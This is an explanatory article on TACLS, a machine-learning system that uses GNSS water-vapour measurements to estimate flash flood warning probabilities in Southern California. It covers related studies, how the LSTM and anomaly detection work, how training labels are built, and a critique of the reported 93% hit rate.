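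All three atmospheric rivers moved southeast and took about 10 hours to cross the study area. Stations in the northwest could therefore detect the moisture hours before it reached the southeast, allowing far more warning than for a thunderstorm that grows over a single ridge. The Peninsular Ranges, inland from San Diego, slowed the atmospheric rivers down.

The researchers also found that hourly rain rates rose where the lines were far apart, meaning the band was moving fast. A network that measures only moisture can therefore also provide a clue to the rain rate. However, this finding comes from only three storms in one month, and a high hourly rate does not necessarily mean a high total. A band that slows down over a mountain rains on it for longer, so it could still leave more water there.

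### Predicting floods from moisture in the Eastern Mediterranean

A close precedent for TACLS comes from the Eastern Mediterranean. In *Flash Floods Prediction Using Precipitable Water Vapor*, Ziskin Ziv and Reuveni (2022) trained three types of machine learning model to use the previous 24 hours of precipitable water to predict whether a flash flood would occur. The data came from nine GNSS stations in the arid part of the region and covered 107 floods. The researchers tested the models with nested cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside some of the data for testing and uses only the rest to train the model and choose its settings.

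The three types gave similar results, and all improved when the researchers added air pressure at the ground. The most useful moisture values were those from two to six hours before the flood. This is encouraging for TACLS because its live data arrive after 15 to 30 minutes, so even the latest of these values would leave about an hour and a half before the flood. The method may work less well elsewhere. Flash floods in this dry region depend mainly on where and when the rain falls, so leaving ground conditions out of a model harms its predictions relatively little.

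In Hayadan's *Forecasting floods using machine learning with an accuracy of over 90%*, Reuveni said that the models could predict whether a flood would occur with an accuracy of more than 90%. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct, so it depends heavily on how many flood-free cases the test contains. The study's abstract reports 107 floods but doesn't give the number of flood-free cases, so the 90% is hard to judge. If there were also 107 flood-free cases, a model that always predicted "no flood" would be 50% accurate, and 90% would be a real achievement, but if there were ten flood-free cases for every flood, that model would be 91% accurate.

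Even a good score on a balanced test is a poor guide to daily use, because floods are rare. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of flood days and 90% of flood-free days, and a flood occurs on one day in 100. Over 1,000 days, the model would predict nine of the ten floods but also 99 floods that did not happen, so only one in 12 of its flood predictions would be correct.

In a follow-up study, *Predicting Eastern Mediterranean Flash Floods Using Support Vector Machines*, Asaly, Gottlieb, Reuveni and colleagues added lightning data to the moisture and pressure data. Lightning needs strong updrafts, so it is direct evidence of lift.

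### How much moisture data improve rain forecasts

Forecasting rain should be an easier test of moisture data than forecasting floods, because it doesn't require predicting what happens once the water reaches the ground. By 2005, NOAA was routinely feeding half-hourly precipitable water data from about 300 stations into its weather models. According to Moore and colleagues, the data improved winter forecasts, and the benefit grew with the number of stations in the central and eastern United States. Improvement was harder to confirm in summer because moisture varies more from place to place then, and rain depends more on heat and instability. The Southwest also had few independent measurements for checking the forecasts.

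A simple approach is to watch for sudden changes in moisture. Chen, Wang and Menenti (2026), in *Short-term rainfall forecasting using GNSS-derived PWV and ZTD variations*, studied four rainstorms in Hong Kong and proposed predicting rain when precipitable water changes by more than 10 mm an hour or the zenith total delay changes by more than 40 mm an hour. These thresholds do not quite match, because at constant air pressure a 40 mm change in delay corresponds to only about 6 mm of precipitable water. Since all four cases were rainstorms, they cannot show how often moisture changes this fast without rain.

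The thresholds may not suit California either. Between the two balloon measurements at San Diego in July 2013, precipitable water rose by only about 1 mm an hour on average. It may have risen faster for short periods, but a forecaster waiting for a rise of 10 mm an hour could well have missed the monsoon moisture approaching.

Machine learning models can pick up less obvious patterns. *How Effective Are Time-Series Models for Precipitation Nowcasting?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) introduces RainfallBench, a benchmark for comparing such models. It contains six years of hourly data on precipitable water, temperature, pressure, humidity, wind speed and rainfall from 140 GNSS stations, 20 on each continent. The researchers tested 17 models at seven stations, typically using 24 hours of data to predict the next six hours of rain.

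Precipitable water had the strongest positive correlation with rainfall of any input, but the correlation was only 0.27, where 1 is a perfect match. A straight-line relationship with moisture would therefore explain only about 7% of the variation in hourly rain (0.27 squared). The models can use more complicated relationships, but they also predicted heavy rain poorly. Their average errors ranged from 3.9 to 4.6 mm in hours with more than 4 mm of rain, about as large as the threshold. Errors were practically zero at the Antarctic station, but only because almost nothing falls there. All the models received the moisture data, so RainfallBench does not show how much those data helped.

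*RainBalance* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, addresses the rarity of heavy rain. At a station in Japan, 80.8% of the hours were dry and only about 1.3% had heavy rain, defined in the paper as at least 8 mm. A model can therefore keep its average error low by nearly always predicting little or no rain. The label "no rain" also fails to distinguish clear skies from the humid hours before a storm.

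RainBalance is an add-on that estimates the probability that the input data at each moment belongs to each of six typical weather states. These probabilities can represent a gradual shift from dry to stormy weather, and the forecasting model uses them along with the original data. The researchers tested four models with and without the add-on, and it reduced the average size of the errors in 93% of the 56 comparisons.

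The benefit for heavy rain was less consistent. At a station in China's Yangtze basin with data every 15 minutes, RainBalance reduced the mean squared error in heavy rain by 35% for forecasts covering two and a half hours, but by only 4% for three hours and 2% for an hour and a half. The models had moisture data with and without RainBalance, so these gains come from handling rare events better. Flash flood warnings are even rarer than heavy rain, and any model that learns from them faces the same difficulty.

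*Integrating GNSS-Derived Zenith Wet Delay into a Weather Foundation Model* (Trentini, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test of the moisture data themselves. The researchers used Aurora, an AI model that has learned general weather patterns from large amounts of past data and can be trained further for a specific task. They trained two copies to predict six-hour rainfall worldwide, using data from 2010 to 2018, but gave the wet delay to only one. They then tested both on April to December 2020.

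The wet delay reduced the root-mean-square error by 1.8% and helped more with heavy rain. The table gives the equitable threat score, which measures how well a model predicts rain above a certain level. The score penalizes misses and false alarms, discounts correct predictions expected by chance, and equals 1 for a perfect forecast.

| Rain level | Without wet delay | With wet delay | Improvement |
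|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest 25% | 0.695 | 0.703 | 1.2% |
| Heaviest 10% | 0.656 | 0.669 | 1.9% |
| Heaviest 5% | 0.581 | 0.604 | 3.9% |
| Heaviest 1% | 0.395 | 0.430 | 8.8% |

For the heaviest rain, the advantage lasted for forecasts up to about 60 or 70 hours ahead. A much smaller version of Aurora gained far more. Its score for the heaviest 1% of rain rose by 50%, though it still did worse than the large version without the wet delay. Trentini and colleagues suggest that a small model benefits more from receiving the total moisture directly because it has less capacity to work it out from its other inputs.

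These results make it plausible that the wet delay helps predict heavy rain, but they do not apply directly to TACLS. Aurora received a global map of estimated wet delays rather than measurements from stations. Another model had produced the map from the humidity in ERA5, after learning from more than 19,000 stations how humidity and wet delay are related. Trentini and colleagues therefore expect real station data to help more, which is reasonable but untested. They also trained each large copy only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance in training.

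Scale is another problem, because Aurora's grid cells are about 28 km across and a six-hour total can hide the short burst of rain that causes a flash flood. The wet delay also made the forecasts slightly worse in a few places, mostly dry regions, which is a reason for caution about California's deserts.

### Models that start from rain

Some flood models avoid the uncertainty about whether moisture will become rain by using rainfall as their starting point. *Diffusion-Based Probabilistic Modeling for Hourly Streamflow Prediction and Assimilation* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), from Pennsylvania State University, describes one such model, which predicts a river's flow hour by hour. *Water Resources Research* has since published the work, according to *The techniques AI uses to create images can help predict floods* (Tkacik, 2026).

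The method, called diffusion, is best known from image generators. During training, the researchers add random noise to river flow records, and the model learns to remove it. To make a prediction, the model starts with pure noise and turns it into a plausible 72-hour flow record in 50 steps. Hourly and daily weather data guide the process, along with a simulation of daily flow and fixed features of the river basin. Because each run starts with different noise, repeated runs produce a range of possible floods.

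The researchers trained the model on 516 US river basins with data from 1990 to 2003 and tested it on later years. They scored it by Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the river's average flow. Its median score was 0.774. Two leading models based on long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which process a time series step by step and retain information from earlier steps, scored 0.763 and 0.756. This small lead disappeared when all the models used weather data from three sources instead of one.

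Recent river measurements made a much bigger difference. When the researchers gave the model the flow from the five hours before the prediction began, its score rose to 0.827. They did not have to retrain it, because it can fill in missing hours of a flow record much as an image generator fills in a missing part of a picture. Even then, it had no statistically significant advantage over the LSTM models for the highest 0.1% of flows, possibly because there were too few such flows. The improvement also requires a stream gauge, and many small canyons do not have one.

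A model of this kind can learn how a particular basin turns rain into runoff, which TACLS cannot observe, but it needs rainfall data. In the tests, Yang and colleagues supplied weather data reconstructed afterward, including the rain that fell during the hours the model was predicting. A forecaster using the model during a storm would have to replace those data with a rain forecast, which would carry the same uncertainty about lift and rain rate that makes moisture hard to interpret.

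## How the software turns moisture data into a warning probability

TACLS began as a way to spare geodesists tedious work. In the 2022 abstract on NASA's list of selected projects, Bock explained that researchers who want to study a real event in GNSS data must first separate it from artifacts and long-term trends, often by hand. Students and individual researchers do this for their own projects, so groups repeat the same work and do it inconsistently. Bock proposed using machine learning to find the parts of the data that need attention and having people interpret them.

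Automation is useful here because no forecaster could check all the data during a storm. A station that produces a wet delay every five minutes adds 288 values a day. At that rate, the 250-station network in Southern California would add 72,000 a day, plus twice as many gradient values.

### Transients and artifacts

The overnight rise in moisture at San Diego during the monsoon of July 2013 was a clear transient. The wet delay grew by roughly 77 mm because moist air had arrived.

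Replacing a station's antenna might create an artifact. For example, if the new antenna picks up more reflections from the ground, the calculated wet delay could jump by 10 mm and stay there, although the air has not changed. The Climate Data Guide's *Total Column Water Vapor* lists false signals from instrument changes among the main limitations of GNSS moisture records. Scientists are still working to correct these signals.

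An experienced analyst can usually tell these two cases apart, because moist air arrives over hours, reaches neighboring stations in turn and eventually moves on, while the new antenna causes a sudden, lasting jump at one station. Small summer thunderstorms, which forecasters need the most help with, are harder to identify. Only one station may register such a storm, and the lack of a similar rise nearby would then wrongly suggest an artifact.

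The distinction also depends on what the user wants to study. SOPAC offers its delay data both for research on extreme weather and for correcting "tropospheric artifacts" in maps of ground movement, where a storm's effect is an error to remove.

Bock's original design was meant for both groups. Its tectonic test case covered the Pacific Rim's subduction zones, where one plate of the Earth's crust slides beneath another. Sometimes the plates slip past each other over days or weeks without the shaking of an ordinary earthquake. GNSS stations register this slow slip as a small drift in their positions. According to the abstract, there is growing evidence that slow slip often precedes large earthquakes and may lead to them. The plan included the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center because large earthquakes in these zones can set off tsunamis. In both test cases, the software would search long series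 of measurements from fixed stations for short-lived changes, so much of the same code could in principle handle either.

### How anomaly detection works

According to Small in NASA Spinoff's *Public Safety*, forecasters look for the moment when moisture in the GPS data starts to rise noticeably. Anomaly detection automates this step by detecting unusual patterns in the data.

NASA describes the machine learning model in TACLS as an anomaly detector that looks for unusual increases in moisture and then determines whether each is an artifact or a transient. To identify an unusual increase, the software needs a baseline for the station and time of year. For example, a precipitable water value of 30 mm might be ordinary at a desert station in August but unusual in January. A long record helps because it contains many years of measurements for each month.

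Some of the software comes from an earlier JPL project, Domain-agnostic Outlier Ranking Algorithms (DORA). The 2022 paper of the same name, by Kerner, Rebbapragada (also a co-investigator on TACLS) and colleagues, presents DORA as a toolbox for scientists with little experience of machine learning. The user writes a short configuration file that specifies the data and the algorithms to run. DORA then gives every sample an outlier score and ranks the samples from most to least unusual. It accepts images, maps, time series and plain lists of measurements.

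DORA includes seven algorithms, and isolation forest is probably the easiest to follow. It relies on unusual values being easy to separate from the rest. Suppose a station's wet delay rises by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 30 mm in six successive hours. The algorithm splits these numbers at a random point between the smallest and largest, then keeps splitting each group the same way until every number is alone.

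The gap between 5 and 30 covers 25 of the 29 mm between the smallest and largest values, so the first cut has an 86% chance of isolating the 30. Isolating the 30 takes about 1.1 cuts on average, compared with 3.9 for the 3. The algorithm repeats this many times with new random cuts and gives the highest outlier scores to the values that needed the fewest cuts. If each sample contains several measurements, such as a wet delay and two gradients, the algorithm also randomly picks which measurement to cut.

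This method needs no labeled data, which is a great advantage when examples are rare. However, the algorithm would give the 30 mm rise the same score if a faulty antenna had caused it. The DORA paper suggests grouping the highest-ranked outliers by similarity, since artifacts may fall into different groups from real events. A person, or a second model trained on labeled examples, still has to decide what each group represents. To train such a model, Bock's team had an archive of thousands of artifacts and transients from three decades of GNSS processing.

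The choice of algorithm also matters. Kerner and colleagues tested DORA on four datasets, and no algorithm did best on all of them. Isolation forest was best at picking out the nine rocks that a Mars rover scientist considered novel among 58 images. Another algorithm, negative sampling, generates artificial anomalies by drawing random values from a range somewhat wider than that of the real data, then trains a classifier to distinguish them from the real samples. It did best on the only time series, satellite radar measurements for 113 places in Kenya that were supposed to be maize fields. The researchers had found that 37 of them were not crop fields. Negative sampling came last on a standard test with pictures of clothing and handwritten digits.

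It is hard to tell from these results which algorithm would suit TACLS. The Kenyan series had one value a month, whereas TACLS receives new data every five minutes, and the researchers did not tune any of the algorithms. NASA writes only that TACLS "incorporates elements" from DORA, without naming an algorithm.

At least one of the seven, DEMUD, would need some adaptation. This algorithm, which JPL has used for planetary exploration, adds each outlier it finds to its model of what is already known, then gives similar outliers a lower priority. That helps a rover avoid photographing the same kind of rock twice, but an atmospheric river raises the wet delay at dozens of stations, and a forecaster wants to see all of them.

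NASA names a second JPL component, the Time-series Forecasting, Evaluation, and Deployment program. The name suggests tools for building, testing and deploying forecasting models. NASA doesn't explain what the program does in TACLS, such as whether it predicts moisture, trains the warning model or only keeps it running.

ECMWF, the European center that produces ERA5, faces a similar sorting problem with its own data. An automatic system checks incoming observations for anomalies and works well, but experts still need time to work out whether an alarm comes from bad data or an error in the weather model, and many alarms require no action. ECMWF plans to use unsupervised learning, which needs no labels, to find the anomalies, and supervised learning, which needs labels, to classify them and judge their severity. TACLS would need a similar division, because an anomaly detector alone cannot identify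 which anomalies correspond to flash flood warnings.

### The training data

A model needs past moisture data and records of when and where forecasters issued warnings to learn from. The team combined these in the Integrated Extreme Weather Dataset. According to SOPAC, the dataset matches five-minute wet delays and horizontal gradients with atmospheric river catalogs, precipitation data and past flash flood warnings.

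The sources are difficult to combine because they describe different things. A GNSS station provides a series of numbers for one place, while a warning covers an area and has a start and end time. An atmospheric river catalog typically contains the outlines of moving bands of moisture. For example, *S-EDARA* (2026), a supplement to a catalog based on ERA5, includes the shapes that a detection algorithm identified as atmospheric rivers, along with indicators of strong vapor transport. Neither NASA nor SOPAC names the catalogs used for TACLS.

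The natural solution is to convert all the data to the stations' locations and five-minute intervals. The following table uses invented values to show part of such a record for one station on a winter afternoon. The negative east gradient means the air is moister to the west.

| Time | Wet delay (mm) | North gradient (mm) | East gradient (mm) | Atmospheric river overhead | Rain in past hour (mm) | Warning in force |
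|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:55 | 190 | −0.4 | −1.1 | Yes | 6 | No |
| 14:00 | 192 | −0.4 | −1.0 | Yes | 7 | Yes |
| 14:05 | 195 | −0.3 | −0.8 | Yes | 7 | Yes |

The team has made the data public so that other researchers can adapt TACLS or train their own models. In NASA's March announcement, Rebbapragada called labeled datasets "a rare commodity in science" because they take so much work to produce. This dataset may well be as useful as the model, since anyone can use it to test a different method on the same storms.

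### From a warning polygon to a label

The last column of the table is the hardest to fill in. SOPAC doesn't explain how the team did it, but the simplest method would be to check whether the station lies inside the warning polygon. A computer can do this by drawing a straight line from the station in any direction and counting how many times the line crosses the polygon's edge. An odd number means the station is inside. If a station is inside the polygon of a warning that runs from 14:00 to 17:00, the 36 five-minute intervals in that period get the label 1, and all others get 0.

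This method would leave out many small warnings. If stations stood on a regular grid 30 km apart, there would be one per 900 square kilometres, so a compact polygon of 450 square kilometres would have only about a 50% chance of containing one. The team could assign a warning with no station inside it to the nearest station, but the air above a station 15 km away might be quite different. The team would also have to decide how to label stations just outside a polygon. The simple method would label them 0, even though their low-angle signals may pass through the same storm.

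If the label changes to 1 only when the warning begins, training penalizes a model for giving a high probability at 13:30 for a warning issued at 14:00, even though a forecaster would want that early alert. Starting the label at 13:00 would reward the alert, but it would also teach the model to flag an hour in which the forecaster may have had good reason to wait. The earlier start changes the output from the probability that a warning is in force now to the probability that one is in force or will be issued within the next hour.

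Older warnings are also less precise, because the National Weather Service issued flash flood warnings for whole counties until October 2007, when it switched to polygons. San Bernardino County covers about 52,000 square kilometres, so a county-wide label could easily apply to stations far from the storm. The moisture record may span three decades, but precise warnings cover fewer than two of them.

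The labels also contain forecasters' mistakes. If a flood came without a warning, the model learns to treat the moisture before it as harmless. Forecasters in San Diego and Oxnard have used GNSS moisture data since about 2013, so some of their decisions already reflect the data the model receives. This could make their warnings slightly easier to predict from moisture than warnings based only on radar.

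Most of the labels are 0. If a station were inside a warning polygon for 20 hours a year, only 240 of its 105,120 five-minute intervals, or one in 438, would have the label 1. Researchers usually deal with such an imbalance by giving the rare cases more weight in training or by including fewer of the common ones.

### How an LSTM reads a moisture series

According to SOPAC, a multi-task LSTM learns from these data. An LSTM suits moisture data because the same wet delay can mean different things depending on the values before it. A delay that has risen to 250 mm over six hours may mean that a storm is approaching, while one that has fallen to 250 mm over six hours suggests that the moist air is leaving.

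*Deep-learning-based prediction of Precipitable Water Vapor in the Chajnantor area*, a 2025 example of the approach, uses a year of readings from a microwave radiometer and weather instruments in northern Chile to predict precipitable water 12 to 48 hours ahead. It cites earlier research in which LSTMs often outperformed statistical and physical models when trained on detailed local data. Predicting moisture is easier than predicting warnings, though, because every measurement provides an example to learn from.

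At each step, an LSTM receives the newest measurements, x, together with its own output from the previous step, h. It also has an internal memory, c. Three gates control the memory. Each gate is a number between 0 and 1, which the network calculates from x and h:

forget gate: f = σ(W₁x + U₁h + b₁)

input gate: i = σ(W₂x + U₂h + b₂)

output gate: o = σ(W₃x + U₃h + b₃)

W, U and b are weights that the network adjusts during training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The network also calculates a candidate, g, from the same inputs. This is the new information that it could add to the memory, and it lies between −1 and 1:

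g = tanh(W₄x + U₄h + b₄)

It then updates the memory and produces a new output:

new c = f × c + i × g

new h = o × tanh(new c)

The forget gate sets how much of the old memory to keep, the input gate sets how much of the candidate to add, and the output gate sets how much of the result to pass on. For example, suppose one memory value represents a build-up of moisture over the past few hours and stands at 0.8, and the wet delay has just risen again. If the forget gate is 0.95, the input gate is 0.3 and the candidate is 0.6, the new memory is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.94. If the output gate is 0.7, the output is 0.7 × tanh(0.94), or about 0.51. A real network has many memory values, and they rarely have such a simple meaning.

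Short time steps make it harder to retain information. There are 72 five-minute steps in six hours and 288 in a day. If the forget gate stays at 0.99, 49% of the memory remains after six hours and about 6% after a day. At 0.999, 75% remains after a day. An LSTM can retain information from the two to six hours before a flood, the period Ziskin Ziv and Reuveni found most useful, but only if its forget gates stay very close to 1.

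The model also needs a way to account for location, because an ordinary LSTM takes in a list of numbers with no built-in information about where the stations are. If it processes each station separately, it cannot detect moisture approaching from the next station, although the horizontal gradients partly make up for this. The team could instead have given the network data from several stations at once. SOPAC does not say which approach it used.

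Google's flash flood model also uses an LSTM but has very different inputs. Google Research's *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* describes how the model combines weather forecasts with local conditions to estimate whether a flash flood is likely in the next 24 hours, on a 20 by 20 km grid. It can therefore predict floods further ahead than a model that relies on measured moisture, but it depends on the rain being forecast in the right place. The Scripps model uses recent measurements, which are better suited to the short period in which forecasters issue warnings.

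### Why the network learns several tasks

A multi-task network has one shared body and a separate output for each task. *Snowledge is Power* (Topp, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple example from water forecasting, an LSTM that uses precipitation and temperature to predict a river's flow, soil moisture, vegetation and the water stored in snow. All four outputs rely on the same internal memory, so what the network learns about melting snow can also help it predict the river's flow.

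During training, the network tries to reduce a weighted sum of the errors on all its tasks. With two tasks, the sum would be:

total error = a × storm error + b × warning error

The weights a and b determine how much each task matters. SOPAC says that its LSTM learns "storm evolution and flash-flood-warning conditions", so it has at least these two kinds of task. The atmospheric river and precipitation data probably provide the correct answers for the storm task. If so, the live model needs only GNSS data, which would fit SOPAC's description of an observation system independent of radar. If precipitation were an input instead, the model could react to rain that had already fallen, and its results would show much less about the value of moisture measurements. SOPAC does not explicitly state in its summary how the precipitation data are used.

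The extra task of recognizing atmospheric rivers could help because warnings are rare. Atmospheric rivers reach California on about 5 to 15% of days, so they provide far more training examples. The shared part of the network can use them to learn how moisture behaves during a storm before it has trained on many warnings. But they are poor training examples for summer monsoon thunderstorms, and giving them too much weight could make the network worse at detecting summer floods.

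The evidence from water forecasting that multi-task training helps is modest. *Snowledge is power* (2026), Upstream Tech's own article about the river model, advertises better accuracy, but the key finding it reports is that the added outputs do not meaningfully reduce performance on river flow, the main task. That does not show an improvement. The clearest test of whether multi-task training helps with flash flood warnings would be to train the same LSTM with and without the storm task.

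### From the network's output to a probability

A network of this kind normally combines its final outputs into a single score, z, and converts it to a probability with the same σ function that the gates use. A score of 0 gives 50%, a score of 2 gives 88%, and a score of −3 gives about 5%. Repeating this for every station produces the values for a map, which the Christmas 2025 image shows in shades of red. The image also covers the ground between stations, so the software must somehow estimate values there.

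Training usually improves the probabilities by reducing a penalty called cross-entropy. If p is the predicted probability of a warning, the penalty is −ln p when a warning was in force and −ln(1 − p) when none was. When a warning was in force, a prediction of 90% gets a penalty of 0.11 and a prediction of 10% gets 2.3, so confident mistakes receive much larger penalties.

An output between 0 and 1 may not be a reliable probability. When a well-calibrated model gives a probability of 30%, warnings are in force in about 30% of those cases. Giving extra weight to rare cases upsets this match. Suppose that, for a certain moisture pattern, a warning was in force 1% of the time, and the researchers count each warned case 99 times. The warned and unwarned cases then have equal weight, and the network learns to output 50%. It may still rank dangerous patterns above harmless ones, but a forecaster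 who took the 50% literally would greatly overestimate the chance of a warning. Researchers can correct the outputs afterward by comparing them with how often warnings occurred. NASA and SOPAC both use the word "probability", but neither mentions calibration.

SOPAC lists a preprint about the model, *Real-Time Flash-Flood Warning Prediction Using GNSS Water Vapor Observations and Deep Learning*. Its public summary omits the number of layers, how many hours of data the network uses for each prediction, how it measures errors in training, the probability at which a result counts as a detection, and how the team divided the data between training and testing. The division is particularly important for five-minute data. If the researchers had assigned individual intervals at random, the model could have trained on 14:00 and 14:10 of a storm and then been tested on 14:05, which would be almost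 the same data. Putting each storm or year entirely in one set avoids this problem. SOPAC describes the testing as independent, which suggests some separation of this kind.

### Two official accounts of the system

NASA and Scripps describe the central model differently. In NASA's June 2026 account, the model inside TACLS is an anomaly detector that finds unusual increases in moisture and classifies them as artifacts or transients. It then sends the map viewer, MGViz, the transients that may warrant a warning. NASA does not mention an LSTM. Its March announcement described TACLS more generally, as a collection of machine learning algorithms.

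In SOPAC's account, the central model is the multi-task LSTM, which comes from a different project, MEaSUREs ESESES. That project is part of a NASA program that produces long-term records of Earth science data. SOPAC writes that the LSTM's outputs are "streamed to the TACLS machine learning framework" and displayed in MGViz. In this account, TACLS therefore receives the model's results, whereas in NASA's account TACLS produces them. SOPAC's summary does not include an anomaly detector or a step for identifying artifacts.

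NASA and SOPAC each report that their system detected 93% of the flash flood warnings in its tests, and list atmospheric rivers, monsoon storms and the remains of tropical cyclones among the test events. They are almost certainly describing the same test, though NASA credits the result to TACLS and SOPAC credits it to the GNSS system built around the LSTM.

Both accounts could be accurate if TACLS names the whole system and the LSTM is one part of it. Bock leads TACLS at Scripps, where SOPAC is based, so the projects may have grown together. The order of the parts would still affect the results. If the anomaly detector came first and passed on only unusual moisture, the LSTM could not flag any warning the detector missed. If the detector came second and removed artifacts from the LSTM's results, it could reduce false alarms but not add hits. For example, if the LSTM detected 95 of 100 warnings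 and the detector wrongly removed two of them as artifacts, 93 would remain.

The LSTM probably produced the 93% result alone or nearly alone. The test compares predictions with issued warnings, and the LSTM is the only component that either account describes as having learned from warnings. SOPAC also reports the result alongside its description of the LSTM. If so, the figure does not measure how well TACLS separates transients from artifacts, the project's original purpose. A test of that ability would need examples of both, such as those in Bock's archive, and would count how often the software classified each correctly. Neither organization has reported such a result.

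The software's code could resolve much of this uncertainty. The 2022 proposal included a commitment to put all of the software in MGViz's public repository, and NASA wrote in June 2026 that both the software and its training data "will be open-source". The code would show which model produces the probabilities and whether anything filters them before they reach the forecaster. It could also explain the "continuous learning" in the system's name, which might mean that TACLS keeps updating its model as forecasters accept or reject its flags, though neither account describes such updates.

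## What the 93 percent figure measures

The 93% figure is the share of forecasters' flash flood warnings that TACLS captured in a simulation, according to NASA. The team ran the system on data from severe weather events between 2017 and 2023. SOPAC gives the figure as "approximately 93%" and adds that the model worked for atmospheric rivers, monsoon thunderstorms and Tropical Storm Hilary. In some of the events, TACLS detected the danger before forecasters issued a warning.

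Neither organization gives the number of warnings in the test, so it is hard to tell how much of the result is due to chance. If the model caught 93 of 100 warnings, its long-run hit rate could plausibly be from 86 to 97%. If it caught 930 of 1,000, the range would be 91 to 94%. The real uncertainty is larger than these ranges suggest because the warnings are not independent. A single atmospheric river can lead to many warnings in one day, and a model that detects the storm will probably catch most of them.

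An overall percentage can also be high when a model does poorly on one type of storm. Suppose 80 of 100 warnings came from atmospheric rivers and 20 from summer thunderstorms. A model that caught 78 of the atmospheric river warnings and 15 of the thunderstorm warnings would score 93%, yet it would miss a quarter of the thunderstorm warnings, for which forecasters have the least time. SOPAC writes that the model "generalized" across the storm types but gives no separate scores. The only tropical remnant it names is Hilary, which should have been easy for a system that looks for unusual moisture to detect, because it brought nearly the moistest air on record to San Diego.

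### What counts as a hit

NASA writes that TACLS "captured" the warnings and SOPAC writes that the model "detected" them, but neither defines its term. Counting hits requires rules for how high the probability must be, how close to the warning polygon it must occur and how long it must last. Lenient rules can give even a poor model a high score. For example, suppose a useless detector flags 5% of all five-minute intervals at random, and a single flagged interval during a warning counts as a hit. A three-hour warning spans 36 intervals, so the detector would catch 84% of such warnings (1 − 0.95³⁶). A real model's output changes more slowly, which would weaken the effect, but several stations near the same polygon would strengthen it. The team may well have used a stricter rule.

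Keeping the test storms out of the training data is just as important. NASA mentions 30 years of training data, which even for the oldest stations, dating from 1991, would run to at least 2021, well into the test period. Unless the team removed the test storms from the training data, the model trained on some of them. NASA doesn't say whether the team did this, and SOPAC's phrase "independent testing" only implies it.

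Setting aside everything from 2017 to 2023 for testing would remove seven of the 16 or so years with precise labels, because warning polygons go back only to October 2007. The team could instead have held out one storm at a time and trained on all the others. This would keep more data for training, but a model tested on a storm in 2018 would then have been trained on storms from 2022, which had not yet happened.

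Stations 20 km apart also record much the same storm, so a test on held-out stations would not be independent if the model had trained on their neighbors. Google's *How does the Urban Flash Flood Model Work?* describes how data was split by both time and location for its flood model. A similar description for TACLS would resolve most of these doubts.

### Why the hit rate needs a false alarm ratio

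A model can reach a hit rate of 100% by flagging every place all the time. Forecasters therefore judge warnings by several measures together, all calculated from counts of hits, misses, and false alarms. A hit is a flag that matches a warning, a miss is a warning without a flag, and a false alarm is a flag without a warning.

hit rate = hits / (hits + misses)

false alarm ratio = false alarms / (hits + false alarms)

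critical success index = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

The critical success index penalizes both misses and false alarms, and equals 1 for a perfect model. It leaves out cases where the model correctly predicted no event, which are so common that including them would make almost any model look good.

The following numbers are invented. Of 10,000 test cases, 100 had a warning and 9,900 did not. In the first three rows, the model catches 93 of the 100 warnings, and these rows differ only in the share of cases without a warning that it flags by mistake. In the last row, it flags every case.

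| Quiet cases flagged | False alarms | Hit rate | False alarm ratio | Critical success index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 93% | 10% | 0.85 |
| 1% | 99 | 93% | 52% | 0.47 |
| 5% | 495 | 93% | 84% | 0.16 |
| 100% | 9,900 | 100% | 99% | 0.01 |

If the model flags 1% of the cases without a warning, 48% of its flags are right, and if it flags 5% of them, only 16% are. As with floods, these shares are low because warnings are rare, with 99 cases without a warning for every case with one.

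NASA and SOPAC report the hit rate without a false alarm ratio, so the 93% would fit any of the first three rows. A forecaster could rely on the model in the top row but would soon ignore the one in the third. The team could also raise the hit rate by lowering the probability at which the model raises a flag, but this would add false alarms. A hit rate therefore means little without the false alarm ratio at the same setting.

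The choice of test events also affects the false alarm ratio. NASA describes the events as severe weather, which suggests that the test contained few ordinary days. If the 100 warnings were among 1,000 cases instead of 10,000, a model that flagged 5% of the quiet cases would raise 45 false alarms, and 67% of its flags would be right instead of 16%. The same model would therefore have a much lower false alarm ratio in a test made up of storms than in daily use. The Southern California network produces 72,000 wet delay values a day, so a model that flagged 1% of them on a dry day would flag 720, although many would probably cluster at the same few stations.

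A useful comparison for the neural network would be a simple rule that flags every station where precipitable water exceeds a set level, such as the 35 mm that forecasters near the Mexican border treated as enough for heavy rain in 2013. If such a rule caught 90% of the warnings with the same number of false alarms, the network would add little, whereas a result of 60% would suggest that the network had learned something valuable. Neither NASA nor SOPAC mentions such a comparison.

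Official scores may use "false alarm rate" to mean the false alarm ratio. Statisticians usually use "false alarm rate" for the share of quiet cases with a false alarm, which is the 1% or 5% in the example. The Weather Service's form for monthly verification statistics, published by the National Academies, also includes a "false alarm rate". But the form counts verified warnings, unverified warnings and floods, not quiet cases, so its "rate" can only be the false alarm ratio. The two measures can differ greatly. In the table, they are 5% and 84%.

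### Learning from warnings instead of floods

All of these measures depend on what the researchers treat as the correct answer. On the Weather Service's form, a warning counts as verified if a flood follows. The TACLS test instead compares the model's predictions with the warnings themselves, without checking whether a flood occurred. The model also learned from past warnings, so it predicts whether a forecaster would issue one.

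One good practical reason for this choice is that warnings are plentiful. The Weather Service issued 5,230 flash flood warnings in 2025, according to a presentation its director, Ken Graham, gave to state emergency managers (Graham, 2026). Ziskin Ziv and Reuveni, who trained their models on floods, had 107 of them. Each warning also comes with a start time, an end time and a polygon. The record of a flood depends on somebody being there to report it, so a flood in a canyon at three in the morning may go unrecorded.

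Warnings also reflect information that isn't in the moisture data, since the forecaster who issued one had probably looked at radar, stream gauges and maps of recent fires. And because TACLS is supposed to help with the decision to warn, predicting that decision is a reasonable task.

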